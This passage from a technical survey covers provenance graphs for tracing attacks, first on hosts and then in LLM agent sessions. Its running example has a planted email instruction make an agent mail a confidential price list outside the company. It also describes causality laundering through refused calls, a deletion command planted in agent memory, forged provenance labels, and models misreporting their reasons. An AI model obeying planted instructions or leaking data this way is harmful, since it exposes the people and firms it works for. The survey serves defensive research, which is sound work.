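Another approach keeps the full graph and ranks its parts for the analyst to review. Hossain and colleagues describe two earlier systems that rank by rarity. PrioTracker favours individual events that have seldom occurred before, and NoDoze scores whole paths. Both need a representative record of normal activity, and an attacker who imitates normal software may not stand out. In one of the DARPA attacks, ransomware posed as CCleaner, a program that normally reads and deletes many files. A harmless backup job then read the newly encrypted files, which made the backup look unusual. Hossain and colleagues designed a competing system, but this example supports their objections.

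In *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance*, Saito (2025) removes activity that occurs often. Removing patterns learned from about 1.4% to 3.2% of a log reduced the search space by up to 52%. Even the largest reduction would leave about half a million edges in a graph of a million, and an attacker could hide by imitating the frequent patterns.

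*SPARSE* (Ying, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) selects edges by their relevance to the alert, in two stages. It first treats every network connection as suspicious unless it is on an approved list. A process that receives data from a suspicious connection becomes suspicious, as do the files it writes, the processes that read those files and any processes it starts. SPARSE stores only the events in this spread. When an alert arrives, SPARSE finds the suspicious paths that lead to it, scores each path as a whole and removes events that appear only on low-scoring paths.

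In one example, an attacker broke into a web server, downloaded a script that collected sensitive data, compressed the data and sent it to another machine. An ordinary backward trace of this attack had about 200,000 edges. The first stage of SPARSE cut this to 27, and the second to 22.

Across 15 attacks, SPARSE cut the average graph from 227,589 edges to 417 and then to 113, in 1.6 seconds. Most of the reduction came from following data that had arrived from outside, before SPARSE scored any paths. About 99 of the final 113 edges were false positives, though a competing system, DepImpact, left 2,473.

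That first stage depends on the attack arriving over the network after logging began. Ying and colleagues exclude insiders with legitimate access. They also exclude attacks designed to look like a harmless chain of events, which is the disguise that caused trouble for the rarity-based systems.

### Query languages and language models as investigators

Recent work gives investigators more control over the search. Shao, Zou and colleagues (2025) note in *PROGQL* that no single way of weighting edges works for every attack, and that existing tools often need more than 100 GB of memory because they load all events at once. Their query language, ProGQL, lets investigators specify where to start, which edges to follow and how to weight them. They can also combine several graphs or keep only what the graphs share, which King and Chen had recommended for intrusions with several detection points.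 ProGQL fetches edges from a database as the search reaches them.

Shao and colleagues wrote ProGQL queries for 14 attacks, with an average of about 19 million events to search per attack. The searches used an average of 5 GB of memory, finished within 224 seconds and kept every attack step. ProGQL took about as long as DepImpact and used an eighth of the memory. In a comparison, one ProGQL query did the work of 32 queries in Cypher, a general graph query language. An analyst can therefore try several ideas quickly, but still has to know which edges are worth following.

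*Minos* gives that decision to language models. One model, the planner, proposes what the attacker probably did before the events already found and specifies records that would support the idea. A second model writes a database query for them. It first counts the matching records, so that a busy system process does not add thousands of edges to the investigation.

For each event returned, one model argues that it is malicious and another that it is harmless. Both must cite evidence, and an ordinary program checks the citations before a third model decides. The debate is meant to counter a single model's tendency to accept the suggestion that an event is malicious. Another model keeps a running summary of the confirmed attack, since the full history would not fit in a context window.

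The test covered 14 attack scenarios from five public datasets and three operating systems. On average, *Minos* found 92% of what belonged to the attack (a recall of 0.92), but about a third of what it returned did not belong there (a precision of 0.64). Its graphs were 49% more compact than those of the systems it was compared with. Because the datasets are public, the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of the attacks, so the results could be better than they would be on a new intrusion.

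Using language models here also exposes the investigation to prompt injection, because the models read command lines and file paths that an intruder may have chosen.

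## Recording an agent session so that it can be traced

To use BackTracker's method on an agent, an investigator needs a record of the session as objects and events. The harness is well placed to make this record because its role is roughly that of the kernel on an ordinary computer. The objects and events in a host graph also have rough counterparts in an agent session.

| On a computer | In an agent session | What the two have in common |
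|---|---|---|
| Process | Context window | Takes in outside data that can shape later actions |
| File | Tool result, or an item in the agent's memory | Carries content from one step to another |
| System call | Tool call | Asks a trusted program to do something |
| Creating a process | Starting a sub-agent (a further session for part of the task) | Begins separate work with material from the parent |

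### Where the comparison fails

BackTracker could rule out file 2 in King and Chen's small example because process C read it only after writing file X. A model, however, receives its whole context again at every step, so email E2, which arrived with call 1, was also an input to the steps that produced calls 2, 3, 4 and 5. Timing can rule out an item as an influence on a call only if the item arrived after the call or the harness removed it from the context before it.

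For an ordinary program, an investigator can use instruction-level tracing to see what a system-call log leaves out. This would help little with a language model, because the model computes each word of output from the whole context.

An agent is in one respect easier to investigate than a browser. A browser that has been open for days holds much state in memory that system-call logs don't preserve, while a model normally starts each step with only its fixed weights and the text it receives. If the harness saves that text exactly, an investigator can rerun the step with or without a suspicious item.

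*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an exception. To avoid repeating work, a model server may keep a KV cache, which stores its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. The paper cites tests on seven families of open-weight models in which cached calculations from an abandoned branch of a session changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's state between turns. A harness that uses such a server should log the cache's identifier or, if the identifier is unavailable, record that.

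### What to record at each step

Each part of the record answers a question that may come up later.

| What the harness records | What an investigator cannot answer without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model input | Could the model still see E2 when it requested call 5? Would it have requested the call without E2? |
| Complete model output | Did the harness carry out what the model requested? Does a rerun behave like the original? |
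| Tool name | Was this call a sink? |
| Arguments | Where did the price list go, and does that address occur in an earlier item? |
| Result | What did E2 tell the agent to do? Did the email in call 5 go out? |
| Time | Which entry in the mail server's log matches call 5? Had page P changed by the time somebody checked it? |
| Identifier for each retrieved item | Did the instruction arrive in E1, E2 or E3? |
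| Model version and settings | Does a rerun use the same model, with the same amount of randomness? |

The exact input includes the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the order of everything in the context. Each step's input repeats the one before, so the harness can store each item once and save, for each step, an ordered list of items and a hash of the assembled text. If every step adds *k* tokens, saving the full inputs of *n* steps would mean storing *kn(n + 1)/2* tokens. For 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, that is about five million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. An investigator can rebuild an input from its list and check it against the hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes.

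This shortcut needs care when the harness shortens the context by replacing old material with a summary. The summary becomes a new item, and the record has to show which items went into it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints that users had set. If the user in the running example had said that the price list must stay inside the company, the summary might omit that rule even though the log still contained it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording what each summary kept and dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript.

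The harness should attach the identifiers itself when a tool returns, and tie each result to the call that requested it. Otherwise an attacker can write a false label into the retrieved text. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying results to calls prevented this. They also want harness code to write the records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

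They would also record who approved an action and what permissions the agent had at the time. Without these records, an investigator cannot tell whether the user clicked "allow" before call 5. In the same study, researchers replayed existing agent logs and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

A developer can collect all this from inside the harness, or from outside it by intercepting traffic. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats these as the two main ways of logging an agent. Interception requires no changes to the agent, but what it captures depends on where the logger is placed. A logger in front of the mail tool would record call 5 but not the context that produced it. Kernel-level logging also misses this kind of context, though it can catch actions that bypass the harness.

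### Which edges come from the log

Even with a good log, an investigator still has to work out much of the graph. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) note in *LEDGER* that when every event is visible, reviewers must still reconstruct which actions mattered for a particular conclusion. The provenance survey by Wang and colleagues helps because it separates nine relations that people often confuse and specifies how an investigator can establish each one.

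| Relation | What it means | How an investigator obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness supplied an item to a step | From the log |
| Generate | A step produced an item | From the log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | From the log if the store keeps versions; otherwise by inference |
| Trigger | The step happened because of this item or event | From the log if the harness started the step automatically; otherwise by inference |
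| Depend-on | The step would have had different arguments, or behaved differently, without this item or earlier step | By inference |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | By inference, or from the agent's own report |
| Support | An item gives a good reason for a claim or action | By inference, or from the agent's own report |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | By inference, or from the agent's own report |
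| Invalidate | A later item with enough authority makes an earlier claim, memory or plan unusable | By inference, or from the agent's own report |

This scheme never adds an edge just because one event followed another. Call 5 came straight after call 4, but that alone is no reason to connect them. The nodes still keep their times, which can rule out impossible edges, much as they do in BackTracker.

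Trigger describes whether a step happened, and Depend-on describes how it happened. If the agent would not have sent any email without E2, then E2 triggered call 5. If the user had instead asked the agent to email the price list to a supplier, and E2 only replaced the supplier's address with the attacker's, the call would depend on E2, but E2 would not have triggered it. An investigator usually has to rerun the step to establish either relation. This is unnecessary when the harness starts a step by rule, such as retrying a tool after an error, because the rule identifies what caused the step.

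False dependencies enter an agent's graph because a Use edge does not imply a Depend-on edge. For example, the harness may supply ten items to a step that depends on only one, and the log will contain ten Use edges.

Wang and colleagues give every edge an origin attribute with four possible values. An instrumented edge comes directly from the harness. A person or another model assigns an inferred edge afterwards, using a test or a judgment. A declared edge is the agent's own claim, such as a citation, or is read from the model's stated reasoning, and they regard this kind as the weakest. A program computes derived edges from the rest of the graph.

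They conclude that no amount of extra logging will produce a Depend-on edge, so developers should log at the level of steps and put their remaining resources into being able to rerun those steps and into a careful procedure for judging support. This is good advice about kinds of edge, but finer logging can still improve the nodes, for example by giving each email its own node. An investigator could split a single inbox result into emails later, but an attacker can make that split unreliable by writing an email that contains what looks like the start of another one.

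### The log of the five calls

The table below shows what a harness might save for the running example, where U is the user's request. It leaves out the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the model's other text, and the model's version and settings, all of which belong in the full record.

| Step | Time | Items in the model's input | Tool and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | U | read_inbox (since: Monday) | E1, E2, E3 |
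| 2 | 09:14:09 | U, E1, E2, E3 | fetch_page (url: the link in E1) | P |
| 3 | 09:14:15 | U, E1, E2, E3, P | read_file (path: prices.csv) | F |
| 4 | 09:14:31 | U, E1, E2, E3, P, F | save_note (text: the summary) | N |
| 5 | 09:14:38 | U, E1, E2, E3, P, F, N | send_email (to: the outside address; attachment: prices.csv) | Confirmation of sending |

To turn this log into a graph, an investigator has to split each line. The model's step, the arguments it wrote, the tool call and the result are separate nodes. Let M1 to M5 be the model's steps and A1 to A5 the arguments they produced. The log then supports these edges directly:

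| Relation | Edges |
|---|---|
| A model step used an item | M1 to U; M2 to U, E1, E2 and E3; M3 to those four and P; M4 to those five and F; M5 to those six and N |
| A model step generated arguments | M1 to A1; M2 to A2; M3 to A3; M4 to A4; M5 to A5 |
| A tool call used an item | Call 1 to A1; call 2 to A2; call 3 to A3; call 4 to A4; call 5 to A5 and F |
| A tool call generated an item | Call 1 to E1, E2 and E3; call 2 to P; call 3 to F; call 4 to N |

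Drawing the edge from call 5 to F assumes that the harness logged the mail tool opening prices.csv and that nobody had changed the file since call 3. Arrows run from a step to what it used or produced, so a Use edge points the opposite way from BackTracker's edges, which follow the direction of influence.

Tracing backward from call 5 leads to A5, then to M5, then to all seven items in M5's input. One of them is E2, and call 1 shows that it came from the inbox. So the log contains a path from the harmful call to the planted instruction, but it also contains the same kind of path to each of the other six items. The first row of the table has 23 edges, and each correctly records what the harness supplied, but the log does not show which of them mattered.

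The log is missing the edges needed to establish whether E2 triggered call 5 or whether the call's arguments depended on E2. Comparing the texts may support a Derive edge between E2 and A5, but that edge would be inferred. The connection between the link in E1 and call 2 is also inferred, even though it looks obvious.

### Recording the graph during the run

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph while the agent works. It extends W3C PROV, a standard provenance vocabulary that describes data, activities and the people or programs responsible for them. It adds types for agents, tools, models, prompts, responses and individual model calls.

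A developer marks each tool function so that the system saves its inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the model saves the prompt, the response, the provider, the model's name and settings such as temperature, which controls randomness. When a tool relies on a model's answer, the system adds an edge from the tool to the model call that produced it. This covers much of the list above, although the first version stores only an identifier and a name for the agent itself.

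Souza and colleagues applied it to a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, an agent asks GPT-4o to choose the settings for the next one, using scores from a physics simulation and its own earlier decisions. A bad choice can therefore affect later layers. They show queries that trace a decision back to the sensor data or forward to the layers it influenced. They demonstrated this on a workflow that imitates the real one, and did not measure how often the traces are right.

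The printing agent is an easier case than the supplier emails because its tool builds a short prompt from a few named inputs, which are already separate nodes. PROV-AGENT treats each prompt as one object. In the running example, the prompt for step 5 would contain all seven items, so an investigator would need further records to tell them apart.

### Rebuilding the graph from an old log

Often nobody has instrumented the agent, and an ordinary log is all that remains. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, describe a prototype that builds a graph from such logs afterwards. It looks for cases where a later call mentions something that an earlier call returned. In a slightly simplified form, the rule is

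*eⱼ → aᵢ if K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(argsᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i*

Here *eⱼ* is an item returned by call *j*, and *K(eⱼ)* is the set of strings that identify it, such as a filename, storage number or web address. The program draws an edge to call *i* if that call's arguments contain one of those strings. The condition *j < i* only rules out edges that run backward in time.

AgentTrails keeps weaker matches, such as shared words or values, as candidates. A language model can then propose changes to the graph, and the program rejects any that refer to missing nodes or violate chronological order. Exact matches, candidates and the model's changes remain distinguishable, so a reader has some idea of how far to trust each edge.

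In the five-call log, the filename would connect F to call 5. The outside address would probably produce only a candidate edge from E2, because it is a value inside the email and does not identify the email. This graph would be much easier to read than one with seven Use edges into the last step, but it could miss implicit propagation. For example, E2 might have contained "send the price list to our usual contact", and the agent might have looked up the address elsewhere.

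Wu and colleagues designed AgentTrails for debugging and comparing runs, where a missed edge usually matters less than it would when investigating a break-in. They have marked 234 correct edges by hand in ten logs as a reference for testing it. They call the early results promising but have not yet published a full evaluation.

### A graph designed for security audits

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM, named after the bills of materials that list a program's components. One layer of the graph contains things that exist before the run or outlast it, such as the model, prompts, tools and long-term memory. The other layer contains what happens during the run, including outside inputs and the agent's goal, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. Edges between the layers show, for example, which action called which tool.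 Nodes and edges also carry security details, such as how far to trust a source, where a parameter came from and whether the user confirmed an action.

An audit rule in Agent-BOM has four parts, written

*R = ⟨v_entry, P_back, P_fwd, C⟩*

The audit starts at *v_entry*, traces backward along *P_back* and forward along *P_fwd*, then checks the conditions *C*. Despite its name, *v_entry* marks where the problem first shows up, which is often closer to a detection point than to the attacker's entry point. The rule for tool misuse would start at the mail tool in call 5. It would look backward for an untrusted source and forward for an effect outside the company, and report a violation if the call also had dangerous arguments and the effect went beyond the user's task.

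Li and colleagues built the graph for OpenClaw, an agent framework. They collected the fixed parts from configuration files and the rest from logs, then added recording points inside the framework to capture how it assembled each full prompt. In one of four test scenarios, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's working folder as a maintenance rule. The agent stored the rule in long-term memory and carried it out in a later session. The graph connected the original message, the stored memory and the deletion.

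Li and colleagues already understood the attacks in these scenarios, so the scenarios show that the graph can represent an attack but not how often it would miss one or raise a false alarm. They also make the evidence look more uniform than it is. An edge for a tool call comes from the harness, but an edge from a reasoning node to a decision may rest on what the model wrote about its reasons, and Wang and colleagues' scheme would class that edge as only declared. The tool-misuse rule requires untrusted content to have influenced the call, but the case studies follow recorded paths without rerunning the model to test that influence.

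Agent-BOM would still suit the supplier-email case better than the other two designs, because its recording points capture how the context was assembled. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the graph will have gaps if a framework's logs omit that process.

### Protecting the record from changes

Wang and colleagues' second attribute, assurance, describes how well a record resists later changes. A record may be merely logged, so that whoever holds the file can edit it; tamper-evident, so that a change leaves a visible sign; or attested, so that an outside party can verify it. Wang and colleagues found no description of tamper-evident or attested traces among the systems they reviewed, including PROV-AGENT. Li and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with Agent-BOM's recording system.

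An ordinary log may be enough for a developer debugging their own agent. It is weaker evidence if the supplier-email company has to convince its customers, because the company controls both the agent and the log.

Shah and Kathrotia propose storing the records where the agent cannot change them and linking them in a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before it. If someone alters the record of call 1, its hash no longer matches the one in the next record. But a person who controls the whole store could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, unless someone else holds a signature or a copy of the latest one. Their threat model excludes an operator who can rewrite the store. They leave open how to handle actions that bypass the log, or an attacker who floods it with events.

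In tests on 240 runs with deliberately introduced faults, the recorder caught violations that did not show up in logs of tool calls alone. Its simple checks took microseconds.

Even perfect protection would not make an inferred edge correct. If an investigator wrongly concludes that page P caused call 5, a hash chain will preserve that error. The graph therefore has to record assurance and origin separately.

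Protection can also conflict with privacy, since a complete record of this session contains the price list and three private emails. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping hashed identifiers in the main log and the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to certify the graph's nodes, edges and order, which would reveal deletions without exposing the contents. With either approach, the text must still be kept somewhere. If the company deletes E2 and saves only its hash, an investigator who finds a copy on the mail server can check that it is the same email. Without a copy, the investigator can't read the instruction or rerun step 5.

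## Marking every tool call that untrusted content can reach

The session log contains a path to call 5 from each of seven items. A harness can work out much the same thing while the agent is still running, by labelling content that came from outside and copying the labels forward. The rule has three parts:

1. When a tool returns content that an outsider may control, the harness labels each item with that item's name.
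2. At each step, the harness gives the context window the union of the labels on everything in it.
3. The harness puts that union on whatever the model writes next, including the arguments of a tool call, and on whatever the call returns.

If Γᵢ is the context at step *i* and *L(x)* is the label on *x*, the rule is

*L(Γᵢ) = ⋃ L(x), over every item x in Γᵢ*

*L(argsᵢ) = L(Γᵢ)*

*L(y) = L(argsᵢ) ∪ new(y), for every item y that call i returns*

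where *new(y)* is {*y*} if *y* came from outside and empty otherwise.

The harness doesn't determine which items the model used, so the rule is as cautious as BackTracker's assumption that a process's output depends on everything it read earlier. Removing E2 from the context would not necessarily clear its label, because anything the model wrote while E2 was in the context has the label too.

### The five calls in both directions

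In the running example, the three emails and page P came from outside. The user's request U and the price list F did not. The harness would label the session like this:

| Step | Label on the model's input | Does the harness mark the call? | Label on what the call returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | No | {E1}, {E2} and {E3}, one for each email |
| 2 | {E1, E2, E3} | Yes | {E1, E2, E3, P} |
| 3 | {E1, E2, E3, P} | Yes | {E1, E2, E3, P} |
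| 4 | {E1, E2, E3, P} | Yes | {E1, E2, E3, P} |
| 5 | {E1, E2, E3, P} | Yes | {E1, E2, E3, P} |

The harness labels the price list at step 3, even though the company wrote it, because an outsider's text could have influenced which file the agent opened. By the end, the harness has marked calls 2 to 5, although only call 5 did any harm.

Tracing backward from call 5 instead leads to the seven items in the context and to all four earlier calls. The agent retrieved five of those items: E1, E2, E3, P and F. Four of the five came from outside, and these are the four in call 5's label.

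Backward tracing starts from a call *c* and collects every item *x* that has a path to *c* in the graph, while forward labelling starts from an item *x* and marks every call *c* that *x* has a path to. Therefore, if both methods use the same edges and the labels name individual items, *x* appears in the backward trace of *c* exactly when *c* carries the label of *x*.

In the example, if the text that caused call 5 came from outside, it is in E1, E2, E3 or P. Tracing in either direction does not narrow the list further.

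The practical difference is that labels are ready before the harness runs a call, so the harness can refuse it, whereas an investigator usually traces backward after the damage. A program can also search backward early enough to prevent harm. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) holds a proposed action until it has found everything in the graph that leads to that action, then checks the action against a policy.

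### How FIDES checks a call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) turns the labelling rule into a defence called FIDES, which gives each piece of data two labels.

The integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture of the two is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines data, FIDES keeps only the people who appear on every list. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

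A single trusted-or-untrusted label is enough to block a call but gives an investigator little information. It would show that something untrusted could have influenced call 5 but would not identify E2. Costa and colleagues also describe an integrity label that lists everyone who could have written the data, which would at least identify the senders.

Just before the harness runs a tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy for that tool. There are two basic policies:

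- **Consequential actions:** the agent may act only if the decision to call the tool, and the arguments, are trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Call 5 fails both because the emails have made the context untrusted and the owner of the outside address is not permitted to read the price list. The attacker wrote E2 and is therefore permitted to read it, but a reader has to appear on every list.

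Labels alone would also stop call 4, so the user would not get the summary note. In Costa and colleagues' tests, an agent may create a file only from a trusted context, and by step 4 the agent in the example has read three emails and a web page from outside.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

FIDES avoids some of these refusals by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the part of the agent that decides which tools to call. It builds on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, with one model for planning and a second, isolated model for handling untrusted text. For the supplier emails, it could work as follows:

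1. The agent reads the inbox. The harness stores the text of the emails in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names, so the planner's context remains trusted.
2. The planner asks the isolated model to compare the emails with the price list. That model has no tools. The harness puts its answer in another variable, which it labels untrusted.
3. The planner asks to save a note and gives the variable's name as the text. The harness checks the request, fills in the text and saves the note.

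In the tests, the policy for creating files checks only the decision to call the tool, not the labels on its arguments, so it allows the note. The instruction in E2 reaches only a model that can't send email, but E2 could still spoil the note. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the isolated model to write an empty summary.

Call 2 is harder, because the planner has to determine whether E1 contains a link worth following. If it reads the whole email, its context becomes untrusted and later calls are refused again. Alternatively, it can send the isolated model a yes-or-no question. FIDES can record in the label that an answer is only a yes or no, and a policy may accept such an answer on the grounds that one bit is too little to carry an instruction. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of the version they tested, since few of the test tasks needed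 them.

Variables also help with tracing, because the log records which variable the planner put in which argument. The log therefore already contains some argument-level provenance, meaning a separate record of sources for each argument.

### What FIDES costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected and rejected them. The checks therefore stopped the remaining attacks, and whether the variables are worth using depends on how many tasks the agent can still finish.

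The zero partly reflects how the test was set up. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This meant that no attack could arrive through a field they had overlooked, whereas a real company could miss one. Costa and colleagues also did not count attacks that only change what the agent writes, such as making it praise a particular hotel, because their policies did not cover these.

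The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with OpenAI's o1 model when nobody was attacking.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completes 84% of tasks and FIDES completes 61%. With GPT-4o, completion falls from 84% to 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes more tasks than the ordinary agent, by 16 percentage points with o1 and 8 with GPT-4o, but that comparison applies the same checks to the ordinary agent.

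The policy causes many of the failures by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as schedule a payment. The policy exists to prevent outside text from determining the agent's actions, so these tasks fail even though the user wants the agent to follow the file.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on FIDES, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to defences like FIDES. They point out that real products often ask the user to approve consequential actions, so an unprotected agent that acts freely is the wrong baseline. If a person can approve the calls that fail a check, the drawback of the defence is the number of times it interrupts them.

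FIDES does well on that measure. With the o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed. Adding labels and checks reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19, with similar completion rates. The count assumes that people approve every harmless call and reject every attack. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking.

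They also built an agent, Prudentia, whose planner has access to the labels and policies. It can ask the user to endorse an untrusted email, after which the harness treats the email as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. Without human help, Prudentia completed 59% of tasks with o3-mini, compared with 50% for FIDES.

I am nervous about endorsement in the supplier case. The instruction in E2 is hidden, so a user who glanced at the email would probably endorse it. Endorsement also removes the label, so an investigator who relied on labels alone could no longer trace call 5 back to E2. The harness should keep the original label in the log and record who endorsed the email and when.

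### Learning from a refused call

FIDES passes labels along with the data that tools return. When the harness refuses a call, the agent gets no data but still learns of the refusal. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes how an attacker could use this.

In Chinaei's example, a planted instruction tells the agent to read a protected password file, and the harness refuses. The agent can infer that the file exists because the refusal was about permissions, not a missing file, and it emails this to the attacker. Similarly, if the harness refused to send prices.csv at call 5 because the file was confidential, the agent could send a second email reporting that the company has a confidential price list.

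Chinaei's defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), sits between the agent and its tools and builds a graph as the session runs. The graph has nodes for tool calls, returned data, individual fields of that data, and denied calls. It has four kinds of edge, all of which follow the direction of influence except the one for fields:

| Edge | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output | A tool call | The data it returned |
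| Input to | Data | A later call that used it as an argument |
| Field of | A field, such as an email address | The record that contains it |
| Counterfactual | A denied call | The next call |

ARM ranks trust in five levels. From lowest to highest, they are tool descriptions, untrusted tool results, trusted tool results, the user's input and the system's instructions. Tool descriptions come last because a malicious tool provider can write whatever it likes in them. A call is only as trustworthy as the least trusted data behind it:

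*MinTrust(v) = min τ(u), over every data item or field u that leads to v*

where *τ(u)* is the trust level of *u*. By default, ARM refuses a call if this minimum is below the level of a trusted tool result. It also refuses a call if a counterfactual edge lies on any path that leads to it.

ARM can treat the fields of a record differently. For example, a contact record may have a name that the company entered and an email address that an outsider supplied. ARM can let the agent use the name but stop it from sending anything to the address. This works only if whoever installs ARM has given the fields different trust levels. Otherwise each field takes the level of the whole record.

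The field edges run from a field to its record, so if a call used only the email address, a backward walk would stop at the address without finding the tool call that returned the record. An investigator would want an edge from the record to the field as well.

ARM also differs from the union rule in what it counts as an input. Its graph has no node for the context window, and its algorithm takes as given a list of the data items that went into the call's arguments. If the list for call 5 included the address from E2, ARM would refuse the call. But if E2 had influenced the agent without supplying any of the arguments, the list might omit it, and the graph would then have no path from E2 to the call.

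### Is a special edge for denials necessary?

Chinaei argues that systems such as FIDES would miss the leak about the password file. I think this depends on the policy. The planted instruction makes the agent's context untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted context for sending email would stop the message. Costa and colleagues used a looser email policy in their tests, which allows a message from an untrusted context if the recipients may read the data in it. That policy could miss the leak, because the fact that a file exists may not have a label.

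For tracing, the harness could record the refusal message as an item in the context. Every later model step would then have an edge to it, as it does to E2. This would catch an agent that waits several steps before passing on what it learned, which ARM's edge to the next call can miss. It would also add even more edges of uncertain value.

ARM's edge is a guess based on timing, as Chinaei acknowledges, and harmless calls often follow a refusal. The algorithm as written seems to have a worse problem, which is that one refusal could block the rest of the session. ARM refuses the call after a denial, that refusal creates another denied-call node, and the new node is linked to the next call. Such edges do less harm in an investigation than in a defence, because a false edge in a trace only adds one more candidate to check.

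Chinaei tested ARM on three scenarios: the leak through a refusal, untrusted text that passes through a formatting tool before the agent emails it, and the contact record with an untrusted address. ARM blocked all three, while a simpler check of the call history blocked none. Each ARM check took less than a millisecond.

These results show that the graph can represent all three attacks and that searching it is fast, but they don't indicate how often ARM would catch an attack in practice. Chinaei built each scenario around a feature that the simpler check lacked, so the outcome was close to guaranteed. The simpler check was also much weaker than FIDES. Chinaei reports no false alarm rate and no large-scale test with a leading model choosing the calls.

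### Who chooses the sources and sinks

Every method here depends on someone deciding in advance which content is untrusted and which tools can do harm. The developer or the company that installs the agent usually makes these choices, which are less obvious than they sound.

The inbox is clearly a source. Mail servers can authenticate an email's sender address, but no one can guarantee that its body is safe. The price list, file F, is also a source if suppliers can upload their own prices to it. Fetching a page can be both a source and a sink, because the page's text comes from outside and the requested address can carry data out.

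Kolluri and colleagues made this kind of decision for a web-browsing agent. They treated clicking, typing and going back to the previous page as consequential, and hovering, scrolling and opening a new tab as harmless. They consider this reasonable for sites like Reddit and GitLab, assuming an attacker can't change what those actions do. The classification would be wrong for a site where scrolling has consequences.

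Some tools change the labels without being sources or sinks, such as one that removes confidential details from a file. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy that defines in advance how each tool affects the flow of information. For a redaction tool, the analysis starts from a failure probability based on the tool's past record. This seems better than assuming that redaction always works, though the past failure rate may be a poor guide when an attacker is trying to make the tool fail.

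Mistakes in the list of sources are more serious for a defence than for an investigation. If the harness does not label page P, it may allow a harmful call that P caused. An investigator who has the full log can add P to the list and search again.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) argues that a list of dangerous operations, or sinks, is not enough to judge an agent's tools. The preprint compares three tools that all run a command on the computer. The first runs whatever the agent supplies, the second replaces the agent's input with a fixed command, and the third checks the input against a list of permitted commands. All three would count as the same sink, although the agent has no influence over the command in the second and only limited influence in the third.

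Cui's program, AgentSecGraph, searches the source code of agent software for this extra information. It starts from each sensitive operation and works backward through the code to find whether an input from the agent can reach it and what checks are along the way. The system in *AgentFlow* (2026) already searches agent programs for paths from prompts to the arguments of sensitive tools, but Cui adds detail about checks and trust.

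AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 code repositories. It found evidence that outside or agent-supplied input could influence 41% of them, and a possible safeguard for 13%. The remaining 59% are not necessarily safe. The program found such evidence for 84% of operations that write files but only 11% of calls to external tools, and Cui attributes such differences partly to what the program can analyse.

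Cui then reproduced 22 behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was still under review, and the other 20 did not count as vulnerabilities because of safeguards or limits on use. These results support the point that an agent can reach a dangerous operation without there being a security flaw. They do not show how common vulnerabilities are, because the cases were not a random sample.

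Cui wants to keep predefined sinks, despite the paper's title. AgentSecGraph needs a list of sensitive operations to start from, and it builds no graph for an operation missing from that list.

For call 5, an investigator could use this sort of analysis to learn what the mail tool was able to do. A tool that can send only to company addresses is a different sink from one that accepts any address, even if both appear in the log as send_email. The code would not show which email's instructions the agent followed.

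The list also needs to include outputs that are harmless by themselves. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's final reply to the user as inconsequential, although they note that a developer could apply a policy to it too. In the supplier example, E2 could have made the agent write a false price in note N. Saving the note would be an ordinary call, and the harm would come later, when somebody placed an order.

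## Why most of a session becomes reachable and how to narrow it

In the running example, the harness marked every call after the first. Longer agent sessions tend to end up the same way because the context window, like a browser or mail program on an ordinary computer, stays open for the whole session. Everything the agent reads accumulates there and becomes input to each later call.

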